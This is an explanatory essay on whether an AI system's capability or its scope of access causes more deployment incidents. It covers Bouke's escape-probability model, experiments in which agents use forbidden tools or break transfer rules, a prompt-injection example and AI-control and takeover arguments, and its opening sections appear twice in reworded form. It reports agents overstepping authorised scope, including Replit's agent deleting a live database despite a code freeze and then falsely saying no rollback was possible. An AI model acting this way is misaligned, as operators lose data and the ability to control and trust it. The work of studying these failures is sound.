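# Capability and scope as causes of AI deployment incidents, and which to limit first

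## What capability and scope mean, and what the dispute is about

An AI deployment incident is an event in which the use of an AI system causes harm or has an effect that the system's operator did not permit. Investigators look for causes in the system's capability (what it is able to do) and its scope (what it can access and is permitted to do). They disagree about which to limit first.

A company connects a small, error-prone language model to its live customer database with the administrator's password. The model can wipe the database by misreading a request. A much stronger model, able to write working attack code but with no tools, can only exchange text with a person and has no access to the database. In this comparison, the sensible first step is to take away the weaker model's password, and one camp in the dispute generalises from this that limiting scope prevents more incidents than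 limiting capability. The other camp responds that the person using the stronger model can copy the attack code and run it. If somebody later gives that model a restricted account on the database, it may also find a way to gain administrator access.

### Ability, tendency and reach

Capability is what a system can accomplish at full effort, given suitable tools. It is separate from access, so a model that can write a correct database query has that capability even when it isn't connected to a database. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks such as OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs.

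A benchmark score does not show how a system will behave in use. That also depends on disposition, which is what a system tends to do when it has both the ability and the opportunity. Two models may be equally able to delete a table and may hold the same password, yet one stops to ask and the other goes ahead. This difference should usually not be classed as one of capability, because deleting a table against instructions takes one short command and little skill.

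Scope also has two meanings. Authorised scope is the set of tasks, data, tools and actions that the operator has permitted. Effective scope is everything the system can reach or change, permitted or not. The two diverge because operators tend to write permissions in prose, while computers enforce them through accounts and passwords. If a company tells its model to clean up the test tables, but the model's password also gives access to the live tables, the live tables are within its effective scope but outside its authorised scope.

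The gap matters most for agents, programs in which a language model chooses tools and acts on the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent whose user had given it SSH access, or remote command-line control of a computer. The agent made changes he had not intended and left the machine unusable. Security engineers try to close the gap with the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs.

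Definitions of "incident" differ on whether an overstep that causes no harm counts. The OECD, whose wording Ezell and colleagues adopt, requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. An agent that opens a payroll file without authorisation but does nothing with it causes no incident in the OECD's sense. The broader definition at the top of this section includes this case because it shows that the agent's effective scope is larger than its authorised scope.

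### What scope consists of

Scope has several parts, and an operator can restrict one while leaving another unrestricted. Data is what the system can read. Tools are what it can use to act, such as a query interface, a mail account or a command line. Permissions determine what it may do through each tool. For instance, it may be allowed to read the customer table but not change it.

Running time and the number of copies determine how often mistakes happen. Suppose an agent makes a damaging error in one task out of a thousand. A single copy that handles ten tasks a day will do damage about once every hundred days. Five hundred copies will do damage about five times a day, even though their ability and what each copy can reach are unchanged. Running time also blurs the distinction between scope and capability. Ezell and colleagues note that agents with a larger computing budget perform better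 because they can retry, search and reason for longer, so limiting running time also removes some ability.

Human approval is the part that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, work out in most detail. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they grade it by the user's role:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
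- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and comes back for advice and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the user steps in only to clear a blocker, supply a password or sign off a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which is lower when the agent has fewer tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended has low agency and high autonomy. Giving it a browser and a command line would raise its agency, and having it check back with its user regularly would lower its autonomy. Both are matters of scope because the operator can set them without changing the model.

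The last part is reversibility, whether somebody can undo what the system has done. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where earlier versions survive, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss-of-control events by severity and by a related property, persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it is under way.

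### Two other meanings of "capability"

In computer security, "capability" has almost the opposite meaning. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and gives its holder certain rights over that resource. An engineer who proposes to "remove capabilities" from a program in this sense wants to narrow its scope, which doesn't change how intelligent the program is.

The other confusion comes from the phrase "capability control", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used it for several methods, including boxing, which restricts a system to narrow channels for affecting the outside world, and stunting, which limits its abilities or the information it gets. Boxing limits scope, while stunting mostly limits capability. Bostrom grouped them because he was contrasting both with "motivation selection", which shapes the system's goals,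 and so its disposition. Readers therefore need to know which method a writer means before they can interpret a claim that "capability control" works or doesn't.

### The argument for limiting scope first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this position its most developed form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think the word "intelligence" muddles capability with power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. They break the fear of losing control over AI into two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, which leaves these two steps as the places to intervene. They say that people who worry about superintelligence see no hope of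 keeping very capable systems from gaining power, and so try to align them, which in the terms used above means shaping their disposition. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from accumulating power.

Most of their methods predate modern AI: least privilege, audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset threshold, and interfaces that let people reverse a change. They put little weight on having a human approve every action, because that person either starts approving everything without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor. They also argue against relying on alignment as the main defence against misuse. A model can judge a user's intentions well only if it knows a great deal about the user, so this defence can widen the model's scope. Giving it all that personal data also violates least privilege and creates something new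 to steal.

None of this helps if scope simply rises with capability, but a worked example by Feng and colleagues shows that autonomy can be a design decision. They fix the model, the tools, the computer and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), then describe how the same agent would handle it at each of their five levels. The example is a sketch and they ran no experiment, but it shows that the model does not determine the level. Several autonomy scales make scope appear to rise with capability. The one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* runs from a system that can carry out a single automated task to one that can carry out a range of them, which describes ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

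Zheng and colleagues accept the separation and add a qualification that I find hard to dispute: capability should set a ceiling on permission.

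## What capability and scope mean, and what the dispute is about

An AI deployment incident is an event in which an AI system's use causes harm or has an effect the operator did not permit. Investigators look for causes in the system's capability (what it is able to do) and its scope (what it can reach and may do). They disagree about which to limit first.

Suppose a company connects a small, error-prone language model to its live customer database with the administrator's password. The model can wipe the database by misreading a request. A much stronger model that can write working attack code, but has no tools and only exchanges text with a user, cannot touch the database itself. On that comparison, the sensible first step is to take away the weak model's password, and one camp in the dispute generalises from this that limiting scope prevents more incidents than limiting capability. The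 other camp points out that the user can copy the strong model's attack code and run it, and that if someone later gives that model a restricted account on the database, it may find a way to gain administrator access.

### Ability, tendency and reach

Capability is what a system can accomplish at full effort, given suitable tools. It doesn't depend on current access, so a model that can write a correct database query has that capability even when it isn't connected to a database. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks such as OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs.

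A benchmark score does not determine how a system will behave in use, which also depends on its disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has both the ability and the opportunity. Two models may be equally able to delete a table and may hold the same password, yet one stops to ask and the other goes ahead. This difference is usually not one of capability, because deleting a table against instructions takes only one short command and little skill.

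Scope can also mean two things. Authorised scope covers the tasks, data, tools and actions that the operator has permitted, while effective scope covers everything the system can reach or change, whether permitted or not. The two differ because operators often write their permissions in prose, while computers enforce them through accounts and passwords. If a company tells its model to clean up the test tables, but the model's password also opens the live tables, the live tables are outside the authorised scope but inside the effective scope.

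The gap matters most for agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a user who gave an agent SSH access to a computer, meaning remote command-line control. The agent made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. Security engineers try to close the gap with the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs.

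Definitions of "incident" differ on whether an overstep without damage counts. The OECD, whose wording Ezell and colleagues cite, requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. An agent that copies a payroll file it was not authorised to open, and does nothing further with it, may not cause an incident in the OECD's sense. It still makes sense to count the case, because it shows that the agent's effective scope is larger than its authorised scope.

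### What scope consists of

Scope includes the data a system can read, the tools it can act through, and its permissions. Examples of tools are a query interface, a mail account, and a command line. Permissions determine what the system may do through each tool, such as read the customer table but not change it. An operator can restrict one part of scope and leave another unrestricted.

Running time and the number of copies determine how many chances an agent has to make a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a damaging error in one task out of a thousand. A single copy that handles ten tasks a day will make such an error about once every hundred days. Five hundred copies will make about five a day, even though their ability and what each copy can reach are unchanged. Running time is part of scope, but it also affects capability. Ezell and colleagues note that agents with more computing at run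 time can perform better. Such agents retry, search and reason for longer, so a limit on time also takes away some ability.

Human approval is the part that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, work out in most detail. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they grade it by the user's role:

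- Level 1, operator: the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and comes back for advice and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the user steps in only to clear a blocker, supply a password or sign off a consequential action.
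- Level 5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is lower when an agent has fewer tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended has low agency and high autonomy. Giving it many tools and having it check with its user often would raise its agency and lower its autonomy. Both are part of scope because the operator can set them without changing the model.

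The last factor is reversibility, which is whether somebody can undo what the system has done. *Separating Capability from Permission*, an ExxonMobil framework by Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, which it treats as reversible, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a related idea, grading loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way.

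### Two other meanings of "capability"

In computer security, the word means almost the opposite. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and gives its holder certain rights over it. Removing capabilities in this sense narrows a program's scope without making the program less skilled.

The other confusion comes from the term "capability control", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a family of methods that included boxing and stunting. Boxing limits scope by confining a system so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow channels, while stunting mostly limits capability by holding down the system's abilities or the information it gets. Bostrom could group them because he was contrasting both with "motivation selection", which shapes the system's motivations and therefore its disposition. A claim that capability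 control works or doesn't work is of little use until the reader knows which method it refers to.

### The argument for limiting scope first

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They break the feared loss of control over AI into two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they look for ways to intervene in these two steps. They say that people who worry about superintelligence see little hope of keeping very capable systems away from power, and so try to align them,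 that is, to shape their disposition. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from accumulating power.

Their methods are mostly older than modern AI: least privilege, audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset threshold, and interfaces that let people reverse a change. They see little value in having a human approve every action, because that person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They also argue against relying on alignment as the main defence against misuse. A model can judge a user's intentions well only if it knows a lot about the user, so this approach can widen the model's scope. Giving it that personal data also violates least privilege and creates something new to steal.

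Distinguishing scope from capability doesn't help if scope simply rises with capability, and several autonomy scales make it look as though it does. The scale in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) runs from a system that can conduct a single automated task to one that can conduct a range of them, so its levels describe what a system is able to do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. But Feng and colleagues describe how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle the same request (for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at each of their five levels of autonomy. The example is hypothetical, but it is enough to show that autonomy can be a design decision.

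Zheng and colleagues accept the separation and add that capability should set a ceiling on permission. Reviewers first rate an agent's ability from C1 to C5, and the rating caps its permission level, which runs from A1 to A5. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. An application too risky even at A1, where a human starts every task, goes back for redesign. In the company's own use, a data engineering agent with a high capability rating is deliberately kept at a lower permission level than its rating allows. The ceiling also prevents a weak agent from receiving broad permission. The weak model with the administrator's password is dangerous partly because it is weak, so making it less capable would increase the danger.

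Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think that operators can limit scope while capability grows, as do Feng and colleagues. But none of them count incidents, so the claim that limiting scope prevents more incidents than limiting capability would needs other evidence.

### What the critics answer

The opposing view makes two separate claims: capable systems get past limits, and they can do more harm within the limits that hold.

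The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defends the claim about getting past limits in a direct reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that any safety plan should include control, and that control might even work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. But it argues that ordinary security assumes that defenders know which parts of their own system they can trust, such as the spam filter, and that attackers spend only limited effort on any one target. A hostile system far more capable than its keepers would break both assumptions. Intelligence agencies already face a similar problem, so they vet their staff for spies however good their computer security is.

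This argument by analogy applies only if AI becomes that much more capable than the people guarding it. The group expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance, and their case that control is tractable depends on that expectation. Both sides therefore accept that limits on scope can contain a system of modest capability. They disagree about how long systems' capability will stay modest relative to that of the people and tools guarding them.

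*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to the essay, gives the clearest example of how a model can do greater harm while staying within its limits. A model that makes it easier to design and synthesise a pathogen needs no autonomy, because it only answers questions, as its operator permitted, and a person does the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to misuse is to defend the places where attackers act, as email filters do against phishing. That is persuasive for phishing, where a missed message does limited damage, but less so for pathogens, where a single miss could be a catastrophe.

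Both replies also dispute the essay's optimism about access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to the American armed forces, which already use AI widely, and to people who let it answer their email without reading it. The AI Futures Project cites the Grok chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner took it offline only briefly. The group thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption. These examples weaken the prediction that deployers will be careful, but not the advice to be careful. If anything, they suggest that careless access is a large part of the problem.

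The dispute also concerns how capability relates to power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees in part with Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that real-world power comes more from the authority and trust that make people cooperate than from raw cleverness. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence is still necessary for power, and that powerful people who lack it hire it. A deployed agent's authority is an account with certain rights. Either somebody issued the agent that account or the agent found a way in. Greater capability makes finding a way in easier. It also makes the agent more useful, which gives people a reason to issue it more accounts.

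### Past causes, future causes and cheap remedies

A person can consistently believe that excessive access caused most incidents so far, that capability will cause the worst future ones, and that cutting access is still the easiest step to take now. Arguments about this often go wrong by using evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Incident records can help show what caused past incidents, but an incident can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of system factors (training, design, standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the information, the tools, including more tools than the task needs) and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. In their example of a prompt injection, text planted on a web page hijacks an agent and makes it send private data to a stranger. The developer failed to sanitise the input,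 and the agent had access to a malicious page. Fixing either might have prevented the leak, so a tally that assigns one cause to each incident partly reflects the habits of whoever compiles it.

Any claim about what will cause future incidents is a forecast. Incident records describe the systems people have deployed, with the access those systems had. A long list of accidents involving weak models with broad access is good evidence about that combination, but poor evidence about a much stronger model with narrow access if few people have yet run one.

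How easy it is to limit capability or scope depends on who is doing it. A company that uses another company's model can revoke a password in minutes, but it can make the model less capable only by switching to a different one. The model's developer can withhold the model or train it differently, but can't see every password that customers give it. Narrowing access also reduces the work the agent can do. An easy remedy can be worth applying even if it doesn't address the main cause of incidents.

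## How capability and scope combine to produce an incident

If an incident has several causes, we can't tell which was the real one without a way to separate their contributions. Bouke (2026) proposes a method in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. It borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients survive or machines run, and which of several possible outcomes comes first.

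### What can happen at each attempt

Bouke treats an agent's run as a series of up to K attempts. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task as authorised (with probability s), stop safely by reporting that it can't do the task or handing over to a person (probability g), or produce an out-of-scope effect (probability e). Bouke calls any out-of-scope effect an escape, even the deletion of a single live table. If none of these happens, the agent goes on to its next attempt.

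A blocked attempt doesn't end the run. If the agent tries to delete a live table and the database rejects the command, the agent is still running and can try something else. Bouke therefore splits the chance of an escape into two parts:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the boundary yield, the chance that such an attempt takes effect. An out-of-scope attempt counts toward a whether the agent confused two table names or knowingly ignored its instructions.

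The total chance that a run ends at any given attempt is h = s + g + e. (Where monitoring software can shut the agent down, the chance of that goes into h as well. The example below leaves it out.) To escape at the third attempt, say, the agent must first get through two attempts without any ending, which has probability (1 − h)², and then escape, which has probability e. If the chances stay constant, adding up these terms for every attempt from 1 to K gives the chance of an escape within the run:

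F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended in some way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. An agent with unlimited attempts would escape with probability e/h. So the risk depends partly on what else could end the run, and an agent that usually finishes early has fewer chances to escape.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent makes an out-of-scope attempt 2% of the time (a = 0.02) and 5% of those attempts take effect (b = 0.05). Then e = 0.001. At each attempt, the agent also has a 5% chance of completing the task and a 2% chance of stopping safely. If it may make up to 50 attempts, then h = 0.071 and F(50) is about 1.4%. The table shows how F(50) changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

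| Change to the example | Chance of an escape | Chance of authorised completion |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.4% | 69% |
| b falls from 0.05 to 0.005 | 0.14% | 69% |
| K falls from 50 to 16 | 0.97% | 49% |
| g doubles to 0.04 | 1.1% | 54% |
| s doubles to 0.10 | 0.83% | 83% |
| The task is impossible within scope (s = 0) | 3.1% | 0% |

Cutting b tenfold reduces escapes about tenfold with almost no loss of completed work, at least if the operator can do it without also blocking legitimate actions. Capping attempts sacrifices more completed work for the same reduction in escapes. If the operator will tolerate an escape chance of at most ε per run, the largest permissible K is ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down. For ε = 1%, the cap is 16 attempts, and the agent then finishes fewer than half of its tasks.

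The impossible task more than doubles the risk because the agent cannot end its run by succeeding. If it also never stopped safely and had unlimited attempts, it would be certain to escape eventually, however small e was.

Suppose the operator makes the tenfold cut in b and runs the agent 1,000 times. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^1000, which is still about 75%. The cut is worthwhile because it lowers the expected number of escapes from about 14 to 1.4. But the operator would need to reduce b about 1,400-fold from its original value to get the chance of any escape below 1%.

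### Why the boundary yield depends on both

Bouke assigns each kind of safeguard mainly to one quantity. Training and instructions act on a and g, and are mostly the developer's responsibility. Isolation, permissions and careful password handling act on b, and are mostly the operator's. Retry limits lower K. On this assignment, scope controls b, K, the number of runs and, outside the formula, what there is to damage. Capability would seem to matter mainly through s, where it helps because a more capable agent finishes sooner.

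b is the chance that a particular agent's attempts take effect, so it depends on the agent's capability as well as the access the operator gives it. Suppose an agent with a restricted database account could try ten out-of-scope actions, and the only one that would succeed is reading an administrator's password left in a configuration file. An agent that picks among the ten at random has a b of 0.1. With the same account, a more capable agent that reads the error messages, works out what kind of account it has and looks for a password might have a b close to 1.

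If the operator deletes the password from the file, b drops to zero for both agents and the difference in skill stops mattering. This is the argument for limiting scope first, and it seems to me decisive for any route the operator knows about. Critics reply that there are also routes the operator doesn't know about. A weak agent will rarely stumble on those, so a boundary with holes can have a low yield for years and then a much higher one after a model upgrade, even if nobody's permissions change.

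The two effects of capability can offset each other. In the worked example, doubling s cuts the escape chance from 1.4% to 0.83%. If the same upgrade also raises b from 0.05 to about 0.084, the escape chance returns to 1.4%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how fast b rises with capability at a boundary of ordinary quality, which cannot be determined from the formula.

### From the chance of an escape to the size of the loss

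Bouke's calculation ends at the first escape, so it counts reading one payroll file the same as wiping the whole customer database. It also excludes harm that an agent does within its authorised scope. Estimating losses therefore requires extending the model.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans. In their version, expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius, which is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach. Severity is lower when somebody is more likely to detect the harm in time and be able to repair it. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

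Bouke's F(K) can stand in for their probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an escape exposes 100,000 customer records at $10 each and that the company can recover 60% of the loss. With F at 1.4%, the expected loss is about $5,500 a run. Cutting b tenfold reduces it to about $560. Leaving b alone but giving the agent access to only 1,000 records reduces it to about $55, and an operator can limit access this way even when unsure that the boundary will hold.

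Nagaraj and Lee argue that the relevant blast radius is the one under attack, when an intruder activates dormant permissions and escalates privileges. This can be much larger than the access anyone had in mind. The attacker's capability also matters, because a more skilled attacker gets more out of the same foothold and may suppress the logs needed to repair the damage.

This is also why multiplying separate averages underestimates the expected loss. Suppose that in 97 runs out of 100 nothing unusual is going on, the chance of a harmful action is 1%, and such an action costs $1,000. In the other three runs an attacker is manipulating the agent, the chance is 20%, and the cost is $100,000. The expected loss is about $610 a run, but multiplying the average chance (1.57%) by the average cost ($3,970) gives about $62. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, whose parameters are also illustrative, the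 expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

### Experiments that vary the parts separately

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the split between a and b. The Tencent team built a simulated workplace and gave five language models legitimate jobs in it, such as sorting a mailbox or migrating a dataset. In every job the agent had an authorised way to proceed. The team kept the operator's policy fixed and varied three things independently, each in half the runs: they made the task more urgent, for instance with an imminent release deadline; they replaced the agent's history partway through with a summary that kept the goal but left out the prohibitions; and they made a forbidden but working tool available at a critical moment.

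Urgency mattered much less than the other two, raising the overall rate of violations from 14.5% to 17.7%. The table pools the runs with and without it, which leaves 300 runs in each cell, and gives the shares in which the agent produced an unauthorised effect:

| | No forbidden tool available | Forbidden tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can still see its limits | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary leaves the limits out | 0% | 55% |

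Ying and colleagues define the no-tool condition as one in which no unauthorised action is executable, so violations were impossible and the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Removing the tool works perfectly in a simulation where the tool list is complete, but it may not on a real computer, where an agent could find a route that nobody listed.

The right-hand column is the informative one. The forbidden tool always worked, so b was effectively 1 and the rise from 9.33% to 55% reflects a change in a. (Both figures are chances over a whole run, so they correspond to F(K), not a.) One of the later test cases shows how this change happens. The operator tells the agent to prepare a rollback of a failed software release but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. When the check fails, the agent asks the owner if its summary includes the prohibition,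 but otherwise performs the rollback on the live system.

Ying and colleagues then ran ten more kinds of job under deadline pressure, with the forbidden tool available. Violations occurred in 62% of the runs without the limits and in none of the 250 runs with them. A few lines of text had a large effect without changing capability or effective scope. Given the 9.33% figure, though, reminding the agent is not a complete defence.

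In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) varied access instead. They asked two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to make bank transfers under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. They tested each request in three settings: with text only, with a transfer tool that blocked violations, and with one that let them through.

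With tools, Llama 3.1 broke the rule or tried to on 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. With text only, the rate was 0%, again by design, since a model without a transfer tool can't transfer anything. In the text-only setting Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rule, so its good behaviour in conversation was a poor guide to what it would do with a tool. The 85% is the highest of five rates for that model. With the same tool and rule, the violation rate was only 12% on requests that invoked an emergency.

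The study's other well-known figures are that, on requests involving some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues measured the attempts in a setting where the software blocked every violation, and the completed transfers in a setting where it blocked none. The ratio of the two figures is therefore not a boundary yield, although Bouke treats them as measurements of a and a × b from the same runs, which would make b one half. The ratio may partly reflect different behaviour in the two settings. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, the agent tried to send $2,000 at once in one setting and sent two payments of $1,000 in the other.

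Bouke cites a small experiment by Ivanov (2025) in which the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested blocking on a larger scale, using six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and prompts that mostly tried to talk the models into misusing sensitive data. Software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal details from the results reduced leaks for all six models, but it did not reduce the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. In the formula's terms, b fell and a stayed the same. However, this measure could hardly have detected an agent that gave up after its first blocked call, because the agents learned about the blocking only when it stopped a call, and a single forbidden call marked a run as unsafe. Rewording the standing instructions did change a, shifting the share of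 runs without a forbidden attempt by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

None of these experiments varies capability on its own, and the evidence on whether more capable agents overstep more often is thin and mixed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks. It also found that, across 24 combinations of model and supporting software, this rate did not correlate with the number of tasks the agents completed. More reasoning made no significant difference to the rate overall.

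Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, found no use of a forbidden tool in 840 runs of two GPT-5.6 models, at either the lowest or the highest reasoning level tested. The temptation was weak, because only 30 of those runs gave the agent a chance to use the tool after it learned that doing so would count towards its target.

Bouke cites contrary evidence from OpenAI's report on the 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The share of agents that used an unauthorised message board rose from about zero at the three lowest reasoning settings to about 7% at the highest. Bouke thinks the results are compatible. Many of OpenAI's tasks had never been solved by any model, and the environment did not block unauthorised actions, whereas an office agent could finish properly by setting the impossible item aside. That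 would fit the formula, in which a low s leaves more time for everything else. This is still an interpretation, because nobody has yet compared the two kinds of task while varying only the agent's ability.

### Where the model stops being reliable

Bouke states that a and b are not separate causes. What an agent attempts depends on the tools available to it and on which earlier attempts failed, and b depends on which attempt it chose. If an operator tightens permissions, the agent may give up, or it may turn to a more unusual route with a higher yield. Multiplying a by b is still exact for a given agent in a given setting, but an operator who changes one can't assume that the other will stay the same.

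The chances also probably change during a run. Ying and colleagues' summaries are one example. When an agent on a long job runs out of room for its full history, the supporting software condenses that history into a summary. If the summary leaves out the prohibitions, a could be close to zero for the first thirty attempts and high for the last twenty. A single average would then badly understate the danger of a long run.

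The assumption that runs are independent is even less likely to hold, since copies of one model working behind the same misconfigured boundary are likely to fail together. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one escape in the 1,000-run example could be anywhere from 0.14% to 100%.

Most of all, the quantities are hard to measure. Bouke audited 22 incident reports and found that they can't be used to estimate a or b, because the reports don't record how many out-of-scope attempts came before the successful one or how many the boundary blocked. If a company's database rejected 999 forbidden commands and accepted one, the company would probably publish a report only about the accepted command. Experiments could supply the missing numbers, but at most eleven of the 102 evaluations Bouke examined score blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

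## Incidents in which ordinary access did the damage

The better incident reports record what a system was supposed to do, what it could reach and what it did, though incident reports can't supply the probabilities in Bouke's formula. In each of the five cases below, a valid account or password already permitted the damaging command. The oldest case doesn't involve AI, but it is useful because the program had almost no capability, so capability can't explain the damage.

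### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges until it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. The router had no authority to trade beyond that, but no control checked the orders leaving it against those coming in.

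*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to old code. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was filled, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg when it received the flag, and the function kept sending orders without counting the shares already traded.

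In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

A broker's router has to be able to trade, but Knight could have capped the amount. The account that accumulated the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The total position grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so anyone watching had to know it already. An enforced cap would have stopped the router early and kept the loss small. The SEC also names simpler remedies that don't involve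 scope. A second technician could have checked the installation, or staff could have acted on the 97 automated emails mentioning Power Peg that they received before the market opened.

A slightly more capable router would have done less damage. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. Moving the counter had, in effect, made Power Peg less capable and therefore dangerous. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

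### Replit's agent and the code freeze, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an application with Replit's coding agent, which wrote and ran code in response to requests in plain English. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr's account, he repeated this many times, including eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

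The agent could delete production data because Replit gave each application a single database for both testing and live use. SaaStr admits that it had never thought to check this. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit then began separating the two databases automatically, which SaaStr thinks would have prevented the deletion.

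Little data was permanently lost. The agent told Lemkin he could not roll back the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to that documentation. If so, a blanket cut in access would have addressed the agent's excess access to data but not its lack of access to the documentation.

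Many retellings rely on the agent's statement that it "panicked" when its queries came back empty. A language model produces such an explanation when asked, and the explanation is much weaker evidence than a log of the commands. The agent also told Lemkin it had destroyed months of work, although he had been building for nine days.

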